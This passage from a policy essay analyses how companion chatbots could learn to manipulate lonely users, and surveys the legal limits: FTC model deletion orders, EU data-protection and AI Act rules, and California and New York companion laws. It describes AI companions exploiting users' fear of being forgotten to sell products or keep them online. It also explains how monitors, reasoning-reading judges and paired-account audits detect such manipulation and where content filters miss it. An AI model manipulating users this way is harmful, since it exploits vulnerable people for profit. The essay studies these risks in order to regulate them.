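Controlling the behaviour may be more realistic than removing the knowledge. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to increase or decrease one trait, relationship-seeking, without retraining the model. Leaving bad examples in the training data may even help. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added text from the abusive forum 4chan to a small model's pre-training data. The model then represented toxicity more distinctly, which made toxicity easier to suppress afterwards. It is unknown whether manipulation works the same way, and anyone with the weights could switch the control off.

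A company could also make what it learns from users' conversations easier to remove by storing it in a separate, smaller set of weights added to an unchanged base model. If the company later had to give up what it had learned, it could detach those weights, though it would still have to trace any other model trained on the combined system's replies.

### Limits on a released model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can control how people use it. It can keep user profiles out of any part of the service that sells things, refuse instructions to promote a candidate, and close the accounts of customers who break the rules.

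A single message gives a monitor little evidence of manipulation. The content filters that Gressel and colleagues tested missed every romance scam, because building trust looks like friendship. A monitor has more evidence if it can read the model's private reasoning. In *CogManip*, the judging model read both the reasoning and the replies to look for aims hidden from the user. Companies can do the same with their own models, but outside auditors usually can't.

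Another approach is to test whether the profile changes what the model does. An auditor could create two test accounts that differ only in a note that the user fears being forgotten, then say goodbye a thousand times from each. If the account with the note received many more replies urging the user to stay, the system would be using the fear to keep people online. The auditor would not need to decide whether any single reply was manipulative, or read real users' conversations.

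Monitoring real users conflicts with collecting less data, because the company has to examine their intimate conversations to check that nobody is exploiting them. None of these limits apply to someone who runs a leaked or published copy of the model.

### Deletion orders in the United States

A model deletion order requires a company to destroy a model because it obtained or used the training data unlawfully. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, which had used photos from its storage app, Ever, to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set these deadlines:

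- within 30 days, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- within 90 days, it had to delete the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent;
- also within 90 days, it had to delete every model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information.

The company had to delete photos, face descriptions and models, which correspond closely to a companion service's logs, profiles and weights, and confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. The order also binds the company's successors and requires the company to tell the FTC within 14 days of filing for bankruptcy. Similar terms for a companion service would help the regulator track the service's models through a sale.

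Harvard's JOLT Digest reports that FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the requirement an "important course correction", because earlier settlements with Google for $170 million and Facebook for $5 billion had let both companies keep what they had built with the data.

A 2022 order is closer to companion services. It covered a weight-loss programme for children run by WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The companies had to destroy specified data and any model or algorithm built with personal information the programme had collected from children under 13. Jones argues that the judge in Character.AI's bankruptcy could apply the same remedy to its models. But both FTC orders were settlements, so they didn't test whether a court would impose deletion on a company that fought it.

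They also concerned much narrower products than a chatbot. Suppose a companion company has built the following models, and a regulator finds that the company used children's chats unlawfully.

| Model | What the company built it from | Would an order worded like Everalbum's cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Public text; licensed from another developer | No |
| Version 1 | The base model and the chats of adults who agreed | No |
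| Version 2 | Version 1 and children's chats | Yes |
| Version 3 | Version 2 and newer adult chats | Yes, because it inherits version 2's weights |
| Reward model | All users' reactions, including children's | Yes |
| Sales model | Replies written by version 3 | Arguably |

If the company had kept version 1, it could go back to that version and repeat the lawful part of its later training. Deletion orders could therefore work reasonably well against companion companies that fine-tune someone else's model.

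Deletion orders are much less suitable for a general chatbot if unlawful conversations entered its pre-training. Read literally, an order covering any model built "in whole or in part" from unlawful data would require deleting the entire model over a single conversation. Replacing it could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and disrupt the work of everyone who relied on it, so a regulator would probably settle for a fine or a promise to leave the data out of the next version. A company could exploit this by mixing intimate conversations into the pre-training data of its largest model, because deleting that model would do the most damage. Regulators could reduce that incentive by requiring developers to keep such conversations in a separate stage of training.

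### When European regulators can order deletion

In Europe, the restrictions on a model depend largely on whether it contains personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that weights can contain personal data even though they are numbers, because training can leave information about people "absorbed" in them. If someone could extract that information by means they are reasonably likely to use, the model isn't anonymous.

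According to Velli's *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* (2025), a company that says its model is anonymous must show that the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from the model, or obtaining it through ordinary questions, is "insignificant". Regulators assess these claims case by case.

If a company trained a model unlawfully, the regulator can fine it, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, but only if this is proportionate. The regulator can consider the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, what is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would be enough. For a companion service, the sensitivity of the conversations would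 favour deletion, while the cost of replacing a large model would count against it.

The EDPB also says that when a company passes on a model that still contains unlawfully used personal data, the new operator must make an appropriate check of where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. Smirks and Pangs may have to do this if it offers Character.AI's models to Europeans. Kentucky's allegations would be a good reason to look at the training records, though they are not a finding of a breach.

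The opinion offers little protection against a more persuasive model. Suppose the company removes names and prevents memorisation, so that nobody can recover anything about Owen from the model. A tendency learned from him, such as mentioning an absent child at bedtime, isn't information about him, so the model could count as anonymous. A regulator could still penalise the unlawful training, but the EDPB says the breach should not affect the later operation of a model that is truly anonymous. Better privacy protection for Owen therefore weakens the case for deleting what the model learned from his conversations.

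Newer guidance could widen this gap. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a July draft says the same dataset can be personal data for one company and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. If regulators applied this to models, weights that were personal data for a companion company might be anonymous for a buyer that didn't have the conversation logs.

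*Opinion 28/2024* says that the rules on sensitive data and on compatible purposes may matter, but it doesn't analyse them. These rules probably provide the strongest objections to training on companion conversations. National law may go further. The EDPB notes that Italian law forbids using data processed in breach of data-protection rules, which could be relevant to the Garante's inquiry into how Replika trains its model.

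### Article 5 and a companion that sells

Data-protection law starts from the data a model was trained on, whereas Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices regardless of the training data. Suppose Owen's AI companion has learned from purchase records that people who feel forgotten spend more. On a bad night, it tells him that children forget faster than parents think and offers him a memory book for his daughter at €15 a month.

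The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all be met for the ban on harmful manipulation to apply.

| Condition | Owen's case |
|---|---|
| Someone markets or uses an AI system | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable |
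| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Probably not at €15 a month |

The guidelines are fairly strict with companies about manipulative techniques. Their examples include messages tailored to someone's vulnerabilities and advertisements that exploit emotional dependency. They also cover systems that learned to manipulate from their training data or from human feedback, even if nobody intended it. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions. That defence would be difficult to argue if the company had rewarded the model for sales.

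To judge whether a technique distorts behaviour, regulators normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react. Where the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider how the particular person would react instead. They don't have to wait for the effect to happen, but they need evidence of a plausible link between the technique and the person's decision. An audit comparing the system's behaviour with and without the profile could help provide that evidence.

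The harm condition is the hardest to meet. Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the guidelines say that psychological harm can build up slowly. If the companion persuaded Owen to hand over his savings or stop seeing other people, the ban might well apply. A small monthly charge would probably not count as significant harm. However, the Act also covers significant harm to a group. A million users paying €15 a month would lose €180 million a year, and a regulator could argue that this is significant even if no individual loss is. A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and partly for that reason the guidelines say that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

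A separate part of Article 5 bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the guidelines define vulnerability broadly enough to include emotional susceptibility, but the susceptibility must still come from one of these sources. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a system that targets older people with scams. Owen is 41, and loneliness after a separation is not one of the sources Article 5 names.

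In a joint study of companion chatbots, SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, criticise this omission because lonely and grieving people are the most obvious market for companions. They also consider the significant-harm threshold too high, especially for psychological harm, and argue that it indirectly permits manipulation up to a point. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, add that some vulnerabilities emerge only during the relationship. If Owen was coping well when he signed up and became dependent four months later, a fixed list of vulnerable groups would not have identified him.

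One argument for the threshold is that, without one, a ban with such large fines might catch ordinary advertising, or a companion that says it enjoyed the conversation. The clinic and BEUC would keep the idea of harm in some form, but they want the Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as harms without requiring physical injury, and to place stricter duties on the most immersive companions. They also want lighter burdens of proof for victims, and a ban on addictive features and exploitative personalisation in the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act.

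Existing consumer law fits the memory book better than Article 5 does. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive can apply if a misleading or aggressive practice is likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise wouldn't, and it does not require significant harm. But the clinic and BEUC consider its picture of a well-informed, rational consumer outdated. The directive also covers only commercial decisions, so it would not help if the companion discouraged Owen from seeing a doctor or influenced his vote.

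Article 5 also applies only to AI systems, and under the Act a model alone isn't a system. A company could therefore probably train a model to exploit loneliness and sell the weights without breaching the ban, which would apply only once someone built the model into a product.

### Companion laws in California and New York

Two American states have laws specifically about companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026.

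| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | If a reasonable person might be misled; always for known minors | At the start, and every three hours in a long conversation |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, with referrals to crisis services | A protocol for detecting it and referring users to crisis services |
| Extra rules for known minors | A reminder every three hours to take a break; measures against sexual content | None |
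| Training on conversations | No rule | No rule |
| Manipulation | No general rule | No general rule |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Neither law would stop Owen's companion from using his fear to sell him a memory book, as long as it told him it was AI. New York's definition of a companion mentions retaining information from earlier conversations to personalise later ones and encourage continued engagement, but the law doesn't limit what the company does with that information. An early draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. A manipulated user would have to rely on older laws against deceptive or unfair business practices.

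Both laws also require companies to detect suicidal thoughts, so a companion service has to be able to recognise despair. Legislators had good reason to require this, but it makes companies less likely to give up training on the conversations from which models learn to do this.
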